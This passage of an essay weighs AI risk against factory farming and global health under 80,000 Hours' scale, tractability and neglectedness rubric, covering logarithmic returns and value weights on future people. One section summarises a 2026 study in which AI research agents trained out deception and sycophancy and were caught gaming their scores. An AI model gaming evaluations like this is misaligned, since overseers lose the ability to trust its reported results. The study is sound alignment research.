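Outsiders can't tell how much each of these revisions contributed, but the reasons for AI's lead over factory farming have shifted. In 2017, AI scored 3 points higher on both scale and neglectedness, and 2 points lower on tractability. Today a few thousand people work on AI risk and about 3,000 on factory farming, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that factory farming is more neglected. It says the potential scale of the risks is a big part of why AI still ranks higher, and it gave OmariZi much the same explanation in *Seeking explanations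 of comparative rankings in 80k*. The sceptic's charge fits this comparison better now than it did when the scores were public.

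## Whether tractability really varies so little

Someone can accept that AI risk is a much bigger problem than factory farming but object that it is also much harder to solve. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) argued that this kind of objection seldom outweighs a large difference in scale. He imagined a conversation between Amy, who thinks cause A is 300 times as big as cause B, and Bernard, who agrees but replies that A might be only a hundredth as tractable. If Bernard is right, A's lead shrinks to a factor of three.

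Kwa thought Amy's claim was ordinary, because malaria kills about 1,000 times as many people as the nerve disease ALS. Many alignment researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 30%, which is 300 times one rough estimate for nuclear war over the next century. Bernard's claim is much bolder than it sounds, because tractability is measured per doubling of resources, and a budget becomes enormous after relatively few doublings.

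### The argument for a hundredfold range

Kwa's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take as a baseline a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving.
2. A problem a tenth as tractable has a 1% chance per doubling. Reaching 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources.
3. Most problems that anyone could solve in principle are at least that easy. With 1,000 times the resources, Kwa thinks humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony, or of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still open when he wrote.
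4. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable as the baseline. Problems that easy are rarely also big and neglected.
5. So for most problems worth considering, a doubling solves between 1% and 100%, which is a hundredfold range.

This range covers 4 of the rubric's 8 points for tractability. Kwa acknowledged that the spread might be closer to three orders of magnitude in practice, and even wider in special cases.

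A calculation shows why it is hard to put tractability below the range. Suppose a field spends $10 million a year. Raising that to $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, would take about 23 doublings. If some budget in between is certain to solve the problem, each doubling solves a little over 4% of it on average. High cost alone therefore can't justify an estimate that the next doubling would solve only 0.1%. Someone who gives that estimate has to believe that money probably can't solve the problem at all, or that the next doubling will achieve much less than later ones.

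### Why returns might be logarithmic

The argument assumes logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or precisely describing human values. He supposed that spending achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold, D, which solves the problem. Nobody knows D even to the nearest order of magnitude. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggested that no tenfold range of budgets should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

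If someone this uncertain drew their beliefs about D on a logarithmic scale, they would get a wide, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt approximated the middle of the hump with a flat line, which makes every doubling equally likely to reach the threshold. If D lies somewhere between x and y, then

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose D lies between $1 million and $1 trillion. That range contains about 20 doublings, so each has about a 5% chance of success. Spending $1 billion, a thousandth of the maximum, gives a 50% chance. The chance that one extra dollar succeeds is proportional to 1/z, so it falls to a tenth when the field has spent ten times as much. In the framework, that fall counts as lower neglectedness and leaves tractability unchanged.

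A second article by Cotton-Barratt extends the idea to fields that contain many problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. The first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million, and the last ten cost $1 billion. Every tenfold increase in spending produces about ten more solutions, so the field's actual results, not just its expected results, follow the logarithmic pattern.

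The logarithmic approximation works if difficulties range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. It doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field that divided its effort equally among all its unsolved problems. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of an extra unit of effort fell by a factor of 1.4 as total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. He warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

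In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looked for empirical evidence in drug approvals, the fall in industrial costs with experience, quality of life and the history of research. Kwa added that mathematicians seem to prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. Each doubling of the profession therefore brings a similar share of proofs.

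Logarithmic returns alone don't establish the hundredfold range. They imply that a problem's tractability stays about the same as its field grows, but one problem could stay at 10% per doubling while another stayed at 0.001%. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming his conclusion, Kwa replied that he was assuming only that tractability changes little with neglectedness, and that the narrow range follows from this. But the range also depends on step 3, the judgement that a thousandfold increase in resources would usually achieve a lot. Someone who rejects the range for a particular problem should explain why that judgement is wrong there.

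### Problems that fall outside the range

Kwa described several exceptions, including problems with roughly linear returns, such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a back garden. If the job takes 100 truckloads at the same price each, doubling spending from one truckload to two clears another 1% of the pile, while doubling it from 50 to 100 clears the remaining half. Tractability then depends on how much people have already spent. Kwa recommended instead estimating the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, which combines tractability and neglectedness in one number.

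Other problems have a threshold that people can roughly locate in advance. One commenter gave the example of finding a COVID vaccine and distributing it to billions of people. Nobody had spent anything on this when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have solved it, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The commenter regarded logarithmic returns as an assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure, and thought those who know more should depart from it. Cotton-Barratt similarly allowed that a project can't be completed for less than 1,000 units if it includes routine work that costs that much. And if a slow method is certain to work at a cost of 100,000, much of the chance of success may come only as spending approaches that amount.

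Some problems may be impossible, and for others nobody knows where to begin. Kwa quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that the physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to attack them. Teleportation might be physically impossible. Even if it is possible, the best way to work on it might be very indirect, such as studying some other branch of physics and hoping for a new theory.

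Another commenter tried to refute Kwa with mathematics problems and ended up persuaded. Squaring an 18-digit number by hand might take 10 hours. An olympiad question might take 100 hours of study, an ordinary research question 3,000, a very tough one 20,000, and a question far ahead of its time 100,000 or more. These times span four orders of magnitude, or about two without the extremes.

However, these hours measure difficulty rather than tractability. On Cotton-Barratt's model, a student who knew only that a problem would take between 10 and 100,000 hours would have about a 7.5% chance of solving it each time they doubled the hours worked. A student who had worked for 100 hours and recognised that the problem would take 20,000 would know that another 100 hours would almost certainly not solve it. So the range of tractability estimates is narrow partly because people can't tell which problems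 are hard, and better information should widen it.

In the same discussion, one side argued that a student who has spent 100 fruitless hours on a problem probably still has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, since the student might find a trick, and that only strong evidence could push the chance below 3%. The other side replied that a student who had tried every known method and couldn't learn new ones might reasonably estimate a chance below 1%. The first side accepted this for some problems but thought that an entire academic field might be less likely to get stuck because it can keep learning.

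In Cotton-Barratt's model, failure has a surprisingly small effect on tractability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no budget will solve the problem, and that otherwise the threshold again lies between $1 million and $1 trillion. The first doubling has a 2.5% chance of success. If the field spends $1 billion and fails, the chance that the problem is unsolvable rises to 67%. But the failure also rules out half of the doublings that could have worked, so the next one has a 3.3% chance, slightly more than the first. Failure lowers tractability only if people learn something else from it, such as that their methods can't work.

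The range also leaves out efforts that do harm. Changes to wild animal populations have such complicated effects that people may not know whether a project helps or hurts on balance. A commenter reported that Luke Muehlhauser, an AI governance grantmaker, considers almost all the interventions he looks into in that field as likely to be net negative as net positive. If the harms and benefits are about equal in size, the expected progress from a doubling is close to zero. A logarithmic score has no lower limit as progress approaches zero, and it can't represent negative progress at all.

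### Whether neglect is a sign of intractability

A more technical objection starts from the definition of tractability. Let R be the resources a problem already gets, U the good that solving all of it would do, and u′(R) the good that the next dollar does. Then

tractability = R × u′(R) ÷ U

Now take two problems of equal scale on which the next dollar does equal good. One receives $1 billion and the other $1 million. If doubling the first budget solves 10% of the problem, doubling the second can solve only about 0.01%, because it adds a thousandth as much money. Equal cost-effectiveness with unequal neglectedness therefore forces tractability a thousandfold apart. (The commenter who raised this objection wrote that the neglected problem would have to be more tractable, but the formula requires the reverse.)

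Kwa replied that the three factors are just one convenient way of describing a problem, and that we need to explain why the good done by the next dollar should fall in proportion to the rise in spending. Cotton-Barratt's unknown threshold offers one explanation. If that explanation is right, a dollar would normally do about 1,000 times as much good on the neglected problem, and pairs like the one in the objection should be rare.

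The same commenter imagined that researchers will solve AI alignment after exactly 20 years of work. The part they will finish by tomorrow is then a tiny problem, and alignment as a whole is a huge one. The same day's work advances both, so their tractability must differ greatly. Kwa answered that anyone who knows the work will take 20 years is no longer ignorant of its difficulty, so the logarithmic assumption doesn't apply.

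These replies are sound, but the objection shows that the hundredfold range makes more sense if funders often overlook good opportunities. If funders were perfectly informed and wanted the same things, they would move money between problems until the next dollar did equal good everywhere. Between problems of the same size, the neglected one would then always be less tractable. Funders plausibly overlook good opportunities in factory farming, since most people give little weight to chickens. This is less plausible for a problem that well-informed funders with similar values have examined and turned down.

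Very neglected fields can also lack anyone to spend the money. One commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisation working on it. Money could help create such organisations, but nobody knows how quickly, and the first doubling might achieve very little. In other cases, restrictions on foreign funding might prevent a donor from carrying out an excellent plan, such as one for reducing air pollution in China.

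### Raising a score by enlarging the problem

People also define problems in ways that make them look similar in tractability. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, but people count only the undernourishment that remains, rather than describing the problem as more than 90% solved. This doesn't affect cost-effectiveness as long as scale and tractability are both adjusted to match the definition, because defining a problem more narrowly reduces its scale but means the same work solves a larger share of it.

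Using the hundredfold range to estimate a problem's tractability after enlarging it can mislead. Suppose a charity wants to vaccinate 100 people, and doubling its budget would let it reach ten of them. It then expands its mission to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom it cannot reach, but keeps the same budget and activities.

| | Original problem | Enlarged, using the hundredfold range | Enlarged, counting people reached |
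|---|---|---|---|
| People who need the vaccine | 100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| Share reached by doubling the budget | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People reached by doubling the budget | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Change in scale | | +6 points | +6 points |
| Change in tractability | | −4 points | −6 points |
| Change in total | | +2 points | 0 |

Scale rises about a thousandfold, but the extra money would still go to the same ten people, so tractability should fall by the same factor. Someone who believes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will lower it by that much at most, and the charity will appear at least ten times as cost-effective as before.

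The same thing can happen by accident, and less obviously, with broad and speculative problems. "Preparing for very rapid progress in AI" might include making sure that humanity eventually divides the resources of other galaxies well. Including that goal greatly increases the problem's scale. The field still looks neglected because hardly anyone works on the goal, and perhaps nobody alive today can do anything about it. An honest evaluator would leave out the parts that present methods can't affect, or assess particular projects directly.

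Many approaches have a hard upper limit of this kind, a share of the problem that they can't exceed however much money they get. No amount of technical alignment research, for instance, might bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero, since people could still build AI without using the results. Tractability can then be split into two parts:

tractability = share of the problem within reach × fraction of that share solved per doubling

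Kwa's reasoning and Cotton-Barratt's model support a narrow range for the second part. They provide much less evidence about the first, which could be 50% for one problem and a millionth for another. Kwa's exceptions cover problems that nobody has a plan for, so the vaccination example doesn't refute him. But the example shows that people have to check each part of a problem for such exceptions, because a broad definition can hide hopeless parts among promising ones.

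This is how a narrow range for tractability can create scale dominance when scale has no limit. If a scorer can enlarge a problem a million times, adding 12 points of scale, and loses at most 4 points of tractability each time because tractability is held within a factor of 100, the broadest problems will always rank highest. If scale stays within the rubric's own range, narrowing tractability's range has little effect on the ranking, as the variance shares showed.

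### What AI risk's tractability score was based on

The rubric's figure for AI risk comes from Robert Wiblin's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, from about 2017. He gave it 15 points for scale and 4 for tractability, the same scores Sadoff quoted, and 8 for neglectedness, for a total of 27. The 4 points for tractability reflect the 1% cut in risk that she considered negligible.

Wiblin gave no calculation for the 1%. He had spoken to Nick Bostrom, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and several researchers in AI safety and policy, most of whom already took the problem seriously, but he reported no survey of how much of the risk they thought extra effort would remove. In the profile, he listed the possibility that the problem is very hard among the main arguments against working on it, and said that progress might be fast or slow.

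The 1% also fits poorly with Wiblin's other remarks. He thought that humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it made the effort, and that easy discoveries remained because so few people had looked. But if returns are logarithmic and the starting budget is $10 million, 1% per doubling means that spending $10 billion would remove only a tenth of the risk, and spending the world's entire economic output would remove less than a quarter. The score looks too pessimistic for someone with his views, unless he was thinking of political dangers that technical work can't remove, or of a deadline, since research has to succeed before dangerous systems arrive.

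The table shows how a tenfold revision in either direction changes the total. The middle column of totals uses the profile's budget of $10 million a year. The last column leaves scale at 15 but uses $1 billion, a rough upper estimate of current spending on alignment and control from 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide.

| Risk removed by doubling effort | Tractability score | Total at $10 million a year | Total at $1 billion a year |
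|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 29 | 25 |
| 1% (Wiblin's estimate) | 4 | 27 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 25 | 21 |

On the 2017 budget, AI risk scores 5 points higher than marsh fever, the invented disease with a total of 22. A tenfold cut in AI's tractability reduces the lead to 3 points. AI would still do about 30 times as much good per worker, though a 3-point gap counts as a close call. Even a hundredfold cut would leave AI ahead. On the larger budget, AI leads by only 1 point, and a tenfold cut puts it behind. The growth of the field has therefore made its tractability matter more.

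The growth also provides a weak test of the 1% figure. Going from $10 million to $1 billion takes between six and seven doublings, so if Wiblin was right, the extra effort should have removed roughly 7% of the risk. For a 10% chance of catastrophe, this is a reduction of 0.7 percentage points. A change that small would be undetectable among expert estimates as far apart as those Hilton reported in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, especially since advances in AI were changing the risk over the same years.

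Hilton was highly uncertain about his verdict that the problem is moderately tractable. He gave no percentage and said other people's assessments varied enormously. The 2026 guide still describes radical disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on AI risk for many years, think nobody can make highly capable AI safe with anything like present methods. Others, often at AI companies, expect to deal with the dangers in the normal course of building the systems. Most people in AI safety think a solution is possible but will take a lot of research and care.

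Both extreme views give extra alignment research low tractability. If the problem is impossible, more research won't solve it, and if companies will solve it anyway, more research adds little. Only the middle view makes the research highly valuable. The pessimistic view also matches one of Kwa's exceptions. A commenter on his post pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Soares ran when Wiblin consulted him, sees no promising way to attack the core of the problem. If the institute is right, the hundredfold range doesn't rule out a score far below 4.

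### Measured progress on alignment in 2026

More recent research shows that some alignment failures respond to effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy). Teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

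For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed. Results were averaged so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on any one test. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

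Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts and the researchers could not, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 tries. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

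A third experiment used a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, which suggests that a small amount of well-chosen work can produce much of the improvement the audit measures.

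The 23% and 29% figures measure how much better a model did on a set of tests after a few days of work. They aren't tractability figures, which would measure the effect of doubling the field's resources. Some of the gains might also have happened anyway, since the third experiment came close to the 72% that Claude Opus 4.8 had already reached through Anthropic's own training.

The tests also cover only part of the danger, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already know how to measure. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may be too rare for anyone to have built a test, or may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Feedback on such failures will be slower and more expensive, so the researchers worry that alignment could improve more slowly than AI's abilities. They also caught the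 agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection could make progress look better than it was.

Cheap automated research also complicates the framework. If agents can do useful alignment work for $4 an hour, a given budget buys much more of it, and the field may soon double its effort several times over. That could reduce the risk a lot even if each doubling still solved the same share of the problem. The extra work would also make the problem less neglected, so one more human researcher might add less than before.

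The results are still good evidence against the claim that nobody has any way to make progress on alignment. They show that researchers can reduce known, measurable failures, which bears on the second part of tractability, the fraction of the reachable share that more effort solves. They don't show how much of the risk is within reach. Two people could agree on every score in the experiments and still put the tractability of AI risk fifty times apart, if one thinks failures of this kind account for half the danger and the other thinks they account for 1%.

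## How much of AI risk's scale estimate is a value judgement

The scale of AI risk is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. The chance is a question of fact, even though nobody can settle it yet, but the severity depends on whose lives count and for how much. Two people can agree that the chance is 10% and still disagree a millionfold about the scale, because one counts only the people who would die and the other also counts everyone who would have lived later.

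### How likely a catastrophe is

The most familiar figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Using the mean instead of the median adds 1 point to AI's scale score.

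The survey asked about similar outcomes in four ways. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, gives a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the survey's framing of the question. Agreement between the four versions only partly answers that objection, because all four are about extinction or something like it, and people may give a higher number simply because the subject was raised.

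Forecasters with good track records tend to be less worried about AI than specialists in the field. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people who had predicted earlier events unusually well) gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while AI specialists gave 12%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-range questions from the tournament and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well, so we can't use their records to decide whom to believe about 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which both kinds of forecaster thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of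 extinction.

The table also includes some individual estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives those of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The philosopher Toby Ord got his estimate by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe.

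| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% (median) |
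| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10% to 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 50% (mean) |

The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, so its answer is weak evidence of informed opinion in general. Even with that answer included, the highest figure is only about 25 times the lowest, a difference of just under 3 points. The wider range Hilton reported, from 0.5% to well over 50%, covers at least 4 points.

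Estimates of AI risk depend somewhat on values, because people have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks people could live well in a world that AI controls will count fewer outcomes as catastrophic than someone who thinks losing control is a disaster in itself.

### Comparing AI with other existential risks

If two risks would end the same future, the value we place on that future doesn't affect their relative scale. The 300-fold gap that Kwa found between AI and nuclear war comes from a 30% chance for AI and Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war. If a lost future is worth V, the ratio is 0.3V ÷ 0.001V, which is 300 whether V is 8 billion lives or a trillion times as many.

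Values matter again if a catastrophe could leave survivors. Ord's 0.1% covers only nuclear wars that permanently destroy humanity's potential. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and Shulman and Thornley (2024) assume in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people, so nuclear war kills 250 million people in expectation. A 30% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people means 2.4 billion expected deaths. AI's lead is therefore about tenfold for someone who counts only these deaths and 300-fold for a longtermist, although both accept the same probabilities. The difference between those leads is 3 points, which is enough to make a clear ranking close.

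### Counting only people alive today

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and the 8 billion people now alive have 35 years of healthy life left on average. The expected loss is 800 million lives, or 28 billion QALYs.

80,000 Hours' rubric equates curing cancer with saving 100 million QALYs a year. Malaria is about a third as big a problem as cancer, so ending it would save about 34 million QALYs a year, or 3.4 billion over a century. On these figures, AI risk is about eight times as big a problem as malaria and scores just under 2 points higher on scale. That is a large difference by ordinary standards, but tractability or neglectedness could easily outweigh it.

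AI's lead shrinks if the catastrophe comes late, because people alive today will be older by then and many will have died of other causes. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the century, and people's remaining years range evenly from 0 to 70, the expected loss to those now living falls from 28 billion QALYs to about 7 billion. AI would then be only twice as big a problem as malaria.

But few people who reject longtermism would count so strictly. Most of the children malaria will kill in 2060 haven't been born yet, and a donor can care about them because they will exist whether or not anyone prevents an AI catastrophe. The same donor should also count the children an AI catastrophe would kill in 2060. This donor leaves out only the people who would never be born because of the catastrophe. On that view, the loss stays close to 28 billion QALYs whenever the catastrophe happens, as long as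 the population and its average age don't change much.

Comparing AI risk with factory farming requires a further value assumption, about animals. 80,000 Hours estimates that factory farms kill a trillion animals a year, which would be 100 trillion over a century. Dividing 28 billion QALYs by 100 trillion animals gives 0.00028 QALYs per animal, or about two and a half hours of healthy human life. If we leave out the people whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born, anyone who thinks that sparing an animal a life on a factory farm is worth more than that should consider factory farming the bigger problem.

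### Adding a million future generations

80,000 Hours' illustration has a million future generations, one per century. If each has as many people as are alive today, and an AI catastrophe would prevent them all, counting them makes the loss a million times as large and adds 12 points to the scale of AI risk. Tractability's whole range in the rubric is only 8 points, and the range Kwa considers realistic is 4.

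Part of the million is a forecast. If humanity faced a steady 1% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 100 more centuries after surviving AI, and counting those generations would add only 4 points. Bostrom, like Greaves and MacAskill, reaches far higher estimates by giving some weight to the possibility that civilisation spreads through space.

The rest is a value judgement, and it is a matter of degree. Someone might count a future person a hundredth or a ten-thousandth as much as a living one. The table compares the scale of AI risk with that of malaria under three such weights, assuming that ending malaria has no effects beyond the next century.

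| Chance of AI catastrophe | Future people count for nothing | Each counts for 1/10,000 | Each counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 times malaria | 2,500 times | 25 million times |
| 10% | 8 times | 800 times | 8 million times |
| 1% | 0.8 times | 80 times | 800,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.08 times | 8 times | 80,000 times |

How much the forecast matters depends on how much weight someone gives future people. For someone who gives them no weight, the difference between a 10% and a 1% risk decides whether AI or malaria is the bigger problem. A longtermist who counts future people fully can accept an estimate of 0.1% and still find AI tens of thousands of times bigger than malaria. People who disagree about AI's rank may therefore argue at length about probabilities when a different estimate would change only one person's mind.

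The middle column shows that even a little concern for the future increases the scale a lot. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that people have reason to care less about the far future than about their contemporaries, because equal concern would make their own lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but that people should plausibly still do much more for the far future than they do now. Floris (2026) reaches a similar position from a theory of rights. He holds that distant future people have less stringent rights than present people, but that respecting those rights should still be a key moral priority. In the table, cutting the weight of future people by 99% removes only 4 of the 12 points.

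Other views change the result more abruptly. Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better, which sets the weight at zero. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Tarsney and Thomas describe, values a new life at its welfare minus a fixed threshold. If future people would have a welfare of 1.5, each adds 0.5 when the threshold is 1 but subtracts 0.5 when it is 2. With the higher threshold, a million future generations would be a very strong reason to welcome extinction rather than prevent it. A person who expects factory farming to last as long as humanity, and counts animals heavily, could reach the same conclusion. So a larger future makes AI risk a bigger problem only for people who expect that future to be good by their own standards.

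### What the rubric's exchange rate implies

Under the published exchange rate in 80,000 Hours' rubric, a cut in extinction risk is not worth far more than the lives of people now alive, even though 80,000 Hours scores scale from a longtermist standpoint.

The rubric puts a 0.00001% cut in extinction risk in the same row as 10,000 QALYs a year. If that percentage is a change in the absolute probability, it is one chance in 10 million. At 35 healthy years each, the 8 billion people alive today have 280 billion QALYs ahead of them, and a ten-millionth of that is 28,000. So on a simple reading, the rubric's figure is about a third of what the cut is worth to living people alone.

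The units make this less certain. The health column is labelled "each year", while the extinction column gives no period. Curing a disease saves lives year after year, so the row might mean 10,000 QALYs every year for decades. But another 80,000 Hours table, which converts total scores into the effect of one extra worker, matches 10,000 QALYs "per year" with the same 0.00001% cut. That could mean that a year of work achieves one result or the other, in which case the 10,000 QALYs are a one-off gain.

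| Reading of the rubric | Value it gives to a 0.00001% cut | Compared with living people alone (28,000 QALYs) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 QALYs once | 10,000 QALYs | 0.36 times | −0.9 |
| 10,000 QALYs a year for 35 years | 350,000 QALYs | 12.5 times | 2.2 |
| 10,000 QALYs a year for a century | 1 million QALYs | 36 times | 3.1 |
| For comparison: a million future generations, counted fully | 28 billion QALYs | 1 million times | 12 |

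The 0.00001% could also be a share of the existing extinction risk rather than an absolute reduction. If that risk is 10%, the cut is a tenth as large, and each of the rubric's first three values is worth ten times as much relative to living people. That adds 2 points, so the highest reading becomes 360 times the value of the living, or about 5 points. But the absolute reading fits the column's heading better, because the heading equates a cut in extinction risk with an equal percentage increase in the expected value of the future.

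None of these readings implies a premium close to a millionfold. If the rubric had counted a million future generations fully, AI would score 9 to 13 points higher relative to any health cause than it does on the absolute readings. The published scores therefore don't support the accusation that 80,000 Hours put AI first by multiplying its scale by an astronomical number of future people. The accusation better fits the organisation's written arguments, which do appeal to a million generations.

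The low rate may reflect a belief that health also helps the future. 80,000 Hours calls the columns "yardsticks" and hopes they correlate with long-run social impact. Someone who gives the distant future great weight might still equate 10,000 QALYs with a small improvement in humanity's prospects if they think healthier people today build a safer and better world. The rate would then depend on an empirical guess about how far the benefits of health spread. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't fully explain these trade-offs because its reasoning is hard to make explicit, so readers can't tell which view produced the numbers.

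### The case for AI risk without longtermism

Perhaps AI can rank first without longtermist assumptions, if it is a bigger problem than malaria even for people who ignore the far future. Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argued that advocates should stop opening with appeals to distant descendants. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill readers under 50 and everyone they know.

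Alexander thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree about what to do. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse saves 7,000 of the world's 7 billion people in expectation. Saving that many through the best health charities would cost about $30 million. He was confident that $30 million could buy much more than a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of apocalypse. If so, work on existential risk saves more people alive today per dollar than those charities do.

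Holden Karnofsky holds a similar view for a different reason. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he expresses very mixed feelings about whether giving a good life to someone who would otherwise never have existed is as good as preventing a premature death. He still thinks AI deserves attention, because the risk is so large and so neglected that it would be worth focusing on even with much lower estimates of how many people it affects. He is less convinced that such risks would be worth working on if they were very small.

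Shulman and Thornley provide the most detailed version of the argument. They apply the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters:

1. Ord's estimates for the three risks combine to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.
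2. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more. At the lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.
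5. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefits exceed the costs even if only Americans alive today count. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. With a mid-range value for a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley allot up to $10 billion of their package's itemised total of about $320 billion to AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of 10% a century implies an AI risk of about 1% for one decade, so the money would need to remove only about one part in 700 of that risk.

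Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments guided by this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments that put future generations first. Caring about later generations matters mainly for projects that do little for people today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. A government committed to strong longtermism might also cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept.

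### Where the case falls short

Passing a government's test is much easier than beating the best charities. Worldwide, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life. A more optimistic cut of 0.5 points lowers this to $16,000, still about five times what GiveWell's recommended charities spend to save a child's life. The AI portion could save more lives per dollar than the package as a whole, but $10 billion would have to remove about 6% of the decade's AI risk to match those charities.

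Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) makes this kind of comparison for several causes. For AI, he used 80,000 Hours' estimate that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk, and Ord's estimate that the risk is 10%. He assumed the spending would need to last 30 years. On these figures, spending $3 billion would save 8 million present lives, at $375 each.

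| Cause | Cost per present human life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

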